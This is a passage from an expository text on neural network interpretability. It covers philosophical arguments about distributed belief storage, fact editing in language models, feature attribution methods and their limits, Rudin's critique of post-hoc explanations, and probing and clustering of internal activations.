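Ramsey and colleagues then trained a different kind of network, Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It receives each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the subject and the last eight for the property, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained it on ten true propositions (such as "fish have gills") and six false ones (such as "cats have gills") until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

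The network has 68 weights and five biases, and nobody can point to the ones that store "dogs have fur". Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a causal role in an answer.

Network B had the same design and training as network A, with one more proposition, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new proposition would be one extra node. Here the differences between A and B are many and spread over the whole network, and none of them corresponds to the new proposition. Both networks also store "dogs have fur", as would indefinitely many others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues see no feature of the weights and units that all these networks share. If they are right, psychologists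 would have no use for the category of people who believe that dogs have fur.

They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, and if the networks model thinking itself and not just the hardware beneath it, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. Someone who finds this absurd can take it as an argument against such models. For explaining an artificial network, the narrower claim matters more, because it would rule out natural explanations such as "The system gave this answer because it had stored that fact."

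One of several objections that Ramsey and colleagues discuss is that such toy networks cannot generalise, but Network A correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training data. Another is that each proposition does have its own state, the pattern of activation it produces in the hidden units. For "dogs have fur" the four values are 21, 75, 73 and 12. They reply that a belief lasts for years, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the input is present, and a network has only one such pattern at a time. A critic could instead identify the belief with the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to operate while another does not.

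Ramsey and colleagues concede most to the objection that the propositions might have separate codes that are hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can erase that sentence alone. They admit that a hidden code of this kind would "seriously" undermine their argument, but say their critics must show that one is likely.

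### Whether the question is senseless

Distribution alone does not make it senseless to ask whether a particular fact contributed. If each fact had its own thousand weights, scattered across the network, one could still check whether those weights had contributed. The difficulty arises when the same weights store many facts at once. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich reports that the philosopher Andy Clark called such storage "superpositional".

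Clark argued that even if beliefs are not stored in separate places, one can identify the belief that caused an action by asking what would have happened without it. If I see a car crash and call for help, my belief about the crash was a cause, because I would not have called without it. My belief that cats have fur was not a cause, since I would have called anyway.

Stich's objection uses the Clouseau example again. Suppose that the belief about the train led to Clouseau's conclusion and the belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. This is a standard problem for counterfactual tests of causation whenever there is a backup cause, and it arises for semantic networks too, so it shows a weakness in the test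 rather than a special problem with overlapping storage.

Applying the test to a trained network also requires specifying how to remove the fact. Otherwise, the question has no definite answer. "If the network had not stored that fact" could describe a network retrained without it, but retraining might change every weight, and different random starting weights would produce different networks, which might give different answers.

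Forster and Saidel attack the argument from another direction. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, their reply, reconstructs it as the claim that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, all the representations they encode must be active too. They present a counterexample. A simple case shows how such a thing is possible. Let one output unit add up two weighted inputs. It should give 4 for the cue (1, 1) and 2 for the cue (1, −1). The weights (3, 1) do this, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. They are the sum of two memories:

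(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

Both weights help store both memories, and every cue uses both weights. But for the cue (1, 1), the second memory contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer would be the same if that memory had never been stored. The general claim is therefore false, because overlapping memories can be causally separate.

The separation is perfect here because the two cues are at right angles. But in Network A, the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so any two propositions activate at least two of the same input units. The hidden units also apply a non-linear function to their sums, so the contributions of separate facts do not simply add up. It still makes sense to ask which stored fact caused an answer in such a network, but we may have to name several facts and say how much each contributed, given a stated method of removing them.

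In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues against Paul and Patricia Churchland that when we say someone believes something, we describe a wide range of skills of the whole person, and that this description can be true however the brain divides up its work. This may well be right about people, but it also means that an engineer can't use a report of what a system believes to work out which part to repair.

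### Parts whose function depends on context

The same question arises on a larger scale for real brains. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) define mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition, and argue that neuroscience already has explanations that use neither. These explanations rely on mathematical properties of a whole network, such as how many steps it takes to get from one node to another. Silberstein and Chemero conclude that mechanists must either widen their idea of explanation or accept that it has counterexamples.

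Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that this defeats only one type of decomposition, which he calls *atomism*. Atomism is the view that each part has its own function, which one can describe with little reference to the rest of the system. He agrees that atomism is false of brains and proposes *contextualism* in its place. Contextualism requires only that a researcher can specify what each part does in a given context, and that different parts change their functions across contexts in different ways.

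His main example is area MT, a part of the visual cortex where 94% of cells respond to depth as well as motion, although textbooks describe it as the area for motion. The two responses are statistically independent. Depth responses in MT predict an animal's judgments of depth, and electrical stimulation there can change those judgments. Dividing MT into a motion half and a depth half can't rescue atomism, because almost all the cells do both. MT is not unusual in having more than one function. A review of brain-imaging studies by Anderson (2010) linked the average area of the cortex to nine types of task.

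Burnston also describes how one group of cells could carry different signals. Suppose a cell fires equally often for light and dark stimuli, so its firing rate alone does not show which one is present. The electrical activity around the cell rises and falls in waves. If the cell fires at the peaks for dark and in the troughs for light, another region that is in step with the wave can separate the two. Neuroscientists call this *multiplexing*. The cell's function then depends on its relation to a larger pattern, as critics of decomposition emphasise, but one can still describe what the cell contributes.

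Burnston has the stronger logical argument here, since complex interaction does not imply that decomposition fails. He does not claim to have shown that it always succeeds. Contextualism also makes it easier for decomposition to succeed. In the two-unit code, u₁ = a/√2 when nothing in view has any roundness, so u₁ tracks redness perfectly. "This unit represents red" is true in that context, but it is misleading once the network is shown a ball. A claim about a part's function is therefore only as useful as its statement of the contexts in which it holds, and researchers can rarely list all of these in advance.

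### Changing one fact in a language model

The example of Henry's car keys suggests a direct test for a system that stores facts. The test is whether someone can change one fact and leave all the others as they were. If so, the network is at least partly divisible in the way that Ramsey and colleagues denied. Researchers have tried this on language models since about 2020, under the name *fact editing* or *knowledge editing*.

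Meng, Bau, Andonian and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first searched for the place where a model recalls a fact such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. They disrupted the model's activations and restored them one place at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. There, a table of weights W turns one vector, k, into another, v = Wk, which later layers use. Meng and colleagues treated k as a key that stands for the subject and v as the stored information about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they calculated a vector v* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changed the table to

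W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower, and C records which directions other keys commonly use. The new table turns k* into exactly v*, and C steers the change away from the busiest directions.

In the small network with weights (3, 1), for example, the same formula (without C) changes the answer for (1, 1) from 4 to 6 by adding (1, 1) to the weights, making them (4, 2). The answer for (1, −1) is still 2. But a third cue, (1, 0), overlaps with both, and its answer unintentionally changes from 3 to 4.

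Similarly, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after an edit, and it did so for about 96% of rephrased questions. For questions about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. By these measures, a single fact can be changed almost independently of the others.

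*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test than earlier studies, requiring edited models to answer ordinary questions in full. Methods that had succeeded about 96% of the time in earlier studies succeeded 38.5% of the time. One reason was that earlier tests supplied the correct beginning of the answer when checking each next token, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. When Yang and colleagues made one edit after another to the same model, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits.

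Part of the trouble is interference between keys. Fang, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce it in *AlphaEdit* by restricting each change to directions that leave the outputs for a large sample of existing keys unchanged. They report that adding this step improved most of the editing methods they tried by 36.7% on average. The step protects the facts in the sample but does not guarantee protection for everything else the model has stored.

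Editing one fact should also change some others. If a model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also stop giving directions to it from the Louvre. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran, Yoran and colleagues (2023) tested 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that the methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the model's input worked better than changing the weights. The failure shows that an edit can change the answers to one set of questions without changing the information that the model uses for related ones. It does not show that the model lacks separate beliefs, because a person can also learn that the keys are in the kitchen and keep searching the bedroom.

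Even a perfect edit would not prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each layer was involved in recalling a fact and how well an edit to that layer worked. Knowing how involved each layer was did not help in choosing the best one to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers that seemed to have little to do with the fact. One plausible explanation is that information about the subject passes through many layers, and an edit at any of several points can override it.

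The formula for the edit supports the same conclusion. It leaves the old table W in place and adds a term that cancels the old answer for one key. That term is a separate part with a single function, as Ramsey and colleagues said a belief should be, but it is separate because an engineer added it. The weights that originally encoded the Eiffel Tower's location as Paris may be as entangled as those of Network A.

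## Tracing one output back to its inputs

A doctor who asks why the classifier called one scan dense may only need to know which areas of the image mattered, not whether the network divides into parts. *Attribution* methods score each input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a loan form, for its contribution to one output. Researchers often display the scores for an image as a *saliency map*, which highlights the most important areas.

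Many of these methods treat the network purely as a function from inputs to outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this requirement *implementation invariance*, meaning that the scores must not depend on how the network computes its function. This avoids the search for parts, but the scores then cannot show which steps the network took.

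### Gradients

The *gradient* method measures how the output would react to a tiny change in each input. If S(x) is the network's score for the category "dense", the score of input i is the slope

∂S/∂xᵢ

A program can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training. For S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are the weights w₁ and w₂.

In a network, the gradient varies with the input, and it gives an incomplete explanation where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output S equals the amount of bright tissue t until t reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For a scan with t = 2, the gradient is zero. That is correct for a slight change in t, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 and not 0.

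### Integrated gradients and the baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with this problem by comparing the input with a *baseline* x′, which stands for the absence of information. A program moves from x′ to x in a straight line, records the slope for each input along the way, averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

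For the scan with t = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the bright tissue's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

These *integrated gradients* are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = S(x) − S(x′)

The scores therefore explain why the network's output for the scan differs from its output for the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. For images, the usual baseline is entirely black. A pixel that is black in the scan then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and always scores zero, even if the network relies on that spot being dark. With a white baseline, the same pixel could get a high score. The doctor wanted to know why the network classified the scan as "dense" rather than "heterogeneous", and a black image is a poor substitute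 for a heterogeneous scan. A real heterogeneous scan would be a better baseline, although two patients' scans do not line up pixel by pixel.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the popular method SHAP on them. Let v(T) be the network's average output when the inputs in the set T keep their actual values and the others are "absent". With n inputs, the score of input j is

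Φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · (v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T))

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that j makes when its turn comes. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of scoring inputs in their class of methods has a certain set of desirable properties. Their result concerns the properties of the scores, and leaves open whether the scores answer a particular user's question.

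Twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. In practice, programs estimate the values, often by assuming the inputs are independent.

The word "absent" also needs a definition. The *interventional* version fills in the absent inputs with values from other cases, ignoring how they relate to the inputs that are present. The *observational* version uses only values that fit with the present inputs. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with a high income, rejects the rest, and ignores postcodes. Half of all applicants have a high income, and exactly those applicants live in postcode P. For one of them, the interventional scores are 0.5 for income and 0 for postcode. The observational scores are 0.25 for each, because knowing the postcode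 is enough to predict the approval. The observational scores would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model uses. But computing the interventional scores requires running the model on applicants who do not exist, such as high earners from other postcodes.

### Local surrogate models

LIME approximates the network near one input with a simpler model, called a *surrogate*. A program makes many altered copies z of the input, for instance by hiding patches of an image, and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum

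g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

to the network's outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (S(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. There is usually also a penalty that keeps the weights small or few. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the attribution scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already connected LIME with Shapley values, and the most general version of SHAP estimates its scores by fitting a surrogate of this type.

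LIME needs no single baseline, but someone still has to decide how to alter the input and how near "near" is.

### Equal scores for AND and OR

Two simple functions of inputs a and b, each either 0 or 1, show what these choices can hide. The function "a AND b" gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and "a OR b" gives 1 if at least one is. In this example, both inputs are 1 and the baseline for each is 0.

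For AND, turning on a alone changes nothing, while turning it on after b raises the output from 0 to 1. The two orders count equally, so

Φₐ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

For OR, turning on a first raises the output from 0 to 1, and turning it on after b changes nothing:

Φₐ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

By symmetry, b also gets 0.5 in both cases, but removing one input changes only the first output. For example, if a bank requires both a job and savings, an applicant who has both will be refused after losing the job. If the bank accepts either one, losing the job doesn't change the decision.

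To calculate gradients, one can write AND as ab and OR as a + b − ab, which equal the original functions when a and b are 0 or 1.

| | a AND b | a OR b |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradients | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Change in output when one input is removed | −1 | 0 |

Any complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must split the total of 1 into two halves, so the equal scores are not an arithmetic error. The gradients distinguish the two functions, but for OR they are zero for both inputs, even though the output is 1 only because at least one input is on.

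A surrogate's weights depend on the neighbourhood of inputs it is fitted to. A weighted sum fitted equally to all four combinations of a and b gives each input a weight of 0.5 for both AND and OR. If the fit uses only the original input and the two copies with one input off, the weights are both 1 for AND and both 0 for OR. Changing the baseline can also distinguish the two functions. If a is on and b is off in the baseline, b has a Shapley value of 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

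### Whether a saliency map depends on the network

A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by erasing what a network had learned and checking how much its maps changed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. After each stage they compared the saliency maps with the originals, using rank correlation (1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated) and measures of visual similarity. They ran the same check on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

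Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible through several stages of randomization, because the method multiplies slopes by the input. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero when signs were included.

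In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, a simple image filter with no training, produced very similar pictures.

Later work has made the results for particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, as its maps picked out the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. The outcome of the original check therefore depends partly on the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may also make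 a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change a great deal even if it was wrong to begin with.

The check is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier and found that rank correlations were low after randomisation. The check is useful for ruling out methods for a given task, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights.

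### When methods disagree

People who apply several attribution methods to the same prediction often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

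The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than 10% of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

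Krishna and colleagues asked users how they would settle conflicts between explanation methods. In 86% of the answers, users either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For a OR b, the gradient is zero and the integrated gradient is 0.5. Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern, with gradients consistently close to SmoothGrad and far from integrated gradients. But a user who doesn't know what each method measures has no good reason to trust either result.

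*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This may produce networks that are easier to explain. But this training can't settle which explanation was right for a network already in use, and two methods that agree may make the same error.

### The impossibility theorem

A poor choice of method is only part of the difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask what can be learned from attribution scores about how the output would change if one input changed by up to δ. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a radiologist whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

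Their theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the network's function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question.
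- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally satisfy this.

Now consider any test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises with the input" and "falls with it". Its *sensitivity* and *specificity* are its success rates for the two behaviours, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem states that

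specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, already achieves this.

Two models can give an input the same attribution score but respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. Consider a single input t, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A computes t. Model B computes 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t above that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Completeness requires the score to equal this difference in output, so t scores 1 in both models. But raising t slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. The score depends on the output at the baseline, and changing a flexible function there can always produce any score without affecting its behaviour near the actual value.

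A worst-case result could still be harmless in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all, then checked the answers by rerunning the network with the input changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments are weaker evidence about medical use because they tested single pixels, while a doctor looks at whole areas of a map, though the theorem does extend to groups of inputs.

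The result undermines some published conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival, but the requirement could have affected survival even with values near zero.

The recommended method for questions like these is to run the network many times on altered inputs. With about 20,000 runs, this test would raise no false alarms and would catch over 90% of the networks in which a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. This calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

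Another method is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups can succeed. In the formulas above, AND has only the term ab, which belongs to the pair, while OR has a term for each input and a negative term for the pair. Scoring each input and the pair would therefore distinguish AND from OR, but the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of inputs grows.

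In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a result that isn't limited to complete and linear methods. They consider all the functions a model might be computing, given its output for one input. An explanation rules out some of these functions, and they call it *informative* if the remaining set is less complex, meaning roughly that its functions are less able to fit random data. A gradient is not informative if the model could be any smooth function, because such a function can be changed to have any slope at one point while barely changing elsewhere. SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

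The same methods become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients help if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP helps for shallow trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that, without such assumptions or guarantees, these explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. A trained network is not an arbitrary smooth function, so how much these methods reveal depends largely on what its developer can establish about it.

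### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make decisions about parole, credit or medical treatment should use readable models rather than explain opaque ones afterward.

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even a surrogate model with the right outputs may use the wrong inputs. A surrogate for a model that predicts crime from age and criminal record could use race instead, because the three are correlated. The explanation "You are high-risk because you are black" would then match the model's predictions but misdescribe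 how it made them.

Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog.

She also denies that accuracy requires opacity. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms on fixed data. Being able to read the results, and so correct the data, brought much larger gains. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules do about as well. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suggests a legal rule that would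 forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

The dilemma is a strong argument against trusting a surrogate in place of the model, but a weaker one against explanations in general, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "CLIP answered 'phone' because of the label on the apple" is true, though it leaves out almost everything CLIP does. The example of COMPAS supports openness more directly than it counts against explaining neural networks because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if the company published it.

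### Replies to Rudin

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that approximations can give real understanding. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false in known ways, and even a readable model only approximates the world. Oh argues that an explanation should be true within stated limits and that someone should test it, a standard Oh calls "bounded factivity". For example, if attribution scores from a diagnostic network suggest that a biological process is involved in a disease, researchers could then investigate that process.

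This is a good defence of attribution as a source of hypotheses. But the evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from the experiment, and even a wrong account of the network could lead to a correct hypothesis about the disease. A rejected loan applicant has no comparable experiment for testing an explanation of the decision.

Oh also points out that people accept the judgment of human experts, whose accounts of their own reasoning are often reconstructions. But people usually trust experts because they have a good record, which by analogy supports trusting a network with a good record, not believing the explanation attached to it. Oh limits the defence to accessible models used in science and excludes methods that do no better than chance. The defence is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorem, but anyone who relies on it has to show that their method does better than chance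 for the question at hand.

The other reply is that a readable model may not exist. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns have a clear meaning. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. Nobody has built a readable model that writes text as well as a large language model. Her proposed rule would allow black boxes in such cases, so the disagreement is narrower than her paper's title suggests. A readable replacement also can't explain why an earlier network refused someone a loan, because it can explain only its own decisions.

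### Uses that survive the criticism

Attribution remains useful for finding things to test. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She accepts that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed this. If attribution gave a high score to the corner containing the word, researchers would have a reason to cover it, rerun the network and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers also apply attribution to features inside a network and can check the results by intervening on those features.

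Attribution methods can answer some questions without further testing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. If a model simply adds up the separate effects of its inputs, SHAP recovers those effects. Integrated gradients correctly divide the difference between an output and a stated baseline among the inputs, but this division doesn't necessarily show what would happen if one input changed.

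An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would have led to a loan can get a direct answer if the lender reruns the application with the lower debt. An auditor who suspects that a lender uses postcodes can't rule it out from an attribution score of zero, but can change the postcodes and rerun the applications to test whether they matter. The auditor would still have to check whether other entries on the form stand in for the postcode.

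## Decoding what the internal activity carries

Attribution links an output to the inputs without describing the activity in between. To find out what information that activity carries, researchers can record activations and relate them to something they already understand, such as the sound a letter should have. They were doing this with small networks in the 1980s.

### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to turn spelling into speech sounds. It takes seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights, and it got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words.

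About a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities, so going through them one by one did not get far. Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at averages instead. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced /k/, they computed

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)/N

where each h is the list of 80 hidden activations for one occurrence of that pairing in the training words. There were 79 pairings, and so 79 average vectors. A program then measured the distance between every two vectors, joined the closest pair, and went on joining the closest groups until it had a single tree. It took the distance between two groups to be the distance between their farthest members. If four averages lay on a line at 1, 2, 6 and 9, the program would join 1 with 2, then 6 with 9, and finally the two pairs.

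The main division in NETtalk's tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, and the consonants more by how similar they sound. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights, the trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details.

This bears on the claim by Ramsey and colleagues that networks storing the same proposition need have nothing in common. The three networks shared relations between their activity patterns, but not any weight or unit. Researchers now also use such relations to compare networks with brains. The tree also fits NETtalk's mistakes. The network rarely confused a vowel with a consonant, but often confused similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and in "these".

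The tree did not show how the network arrived at a sound. Averaging over all the words in which "c" is hard removes information about the neighbouring letters that made it hard. The researchers also chose to average by letter and sound, so the tree could not reveal an organisation that cut across those pairings.

A tree also doesn't show where a division comes from. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* reports that the hidden activity arranged vowels by how they are articulated, such as by tongue height, although the code for the sounds didn't include these features. The network's errors followed the same arrangement. But much of this order is already present in how English spells its vowels, so the network could have learned it from the spelling.

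Clustering can also group words that the network pronounces differently. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, studied a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units and found that clustering put "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", even though the network pronounced all four correctly. The output units of such a network take weighted sums rather than measuring distances between patterns, so two patterns can be close together overall and still give very different sums.

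### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum that someone fits to a network's activations in order to read off a property. The researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, records the vector h at one layer, and labels each case y = 1 if the input has the property and y = 0 if it doesn't. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe estimates the probability of the property as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

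where w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by one of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which penalises confident wrong answers most. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on held-out inputs, which played no part in fitting it.

In the two-unit code for redness and roundness, the weights (0.71, 0.71) with b = −0.5 make a probe for red. For a red thing, the units have activities (0.71, 0.71), and the weighted sum plus b is about 0.5. For a round thing, the activities are (0.71, −0.71), and the result is −0.5. A positive result gives a probability of red above one half, so the probe classifies both correctly.

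A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 80% of the test cases have the property, a probe that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time. A probe can also fit its training cases without finding anything. Bullinaria used a related method to find the weighted sum that best separates words with a long "i" from words with a short one. With 160 words in 300 dimensions, the separation was perfect even when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. With all 511 words, the share of the variation that lay between the groups was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. Even then, the weighted sum for the real groups misclassified new made-up words that the network pronounced correctly.

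Held-out testing catches this sort of failure but misses another. Suppose a probe has to classify each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or something else. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe can do well by memorising that "table" is a noun. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a *control task* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

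Take two probes with made-up scores on 1,000 held-out words. The first is linear, and the second has a hidden layer of its own.

| | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 950 right (95%) | 650 right (65%) | 30 points |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 970 right (97%) | 920 right (92%) | 5 points |

The second probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97% may mostly reflect its own capacity to memorise. The linear probe's 95% is better evidence that the layer organises words by part of speech. Selectivity only shows how accurate a probe could have been by memorising, not how much of its accuracy comes from the network.

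A more basic reason to keep probes simple is that a network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a scan's density than the scan does. A powerful enough probe on the raw pixels would be another mammogram classifier. A simple probe can show that a layer has put density into a form that is easy to read. A weighted sum is a sensible standard for "easy to read" because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums.

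### Decoding brain activity

Neuroscientists use nearly the same procedure under the name *multivariate pattern analysis*. A brain scanner measures a signal related to blood flow in each of many small cubes of the brain, called voxels. In older analyses, researchers looked for voxels that respond more to faces than to houses. In a multivariate analysis, they treat the readings from many voxels as one vector, train a classifier to predict from that vector what the person was looking at, and test the classifier on scans that were not used in training.

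In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby and colleagues (2001) used a simple classifier to tell which of several categories a person was viewing, such as faces, cats or shoes. The classifier matched patterns from one half of the data to patterns from the other. It still worked when they excluded from the analysis the areas that responded most strongly to the viewed category. This was evidence for a distributed code, since the weaker responses elsewhere also carried information about the category.

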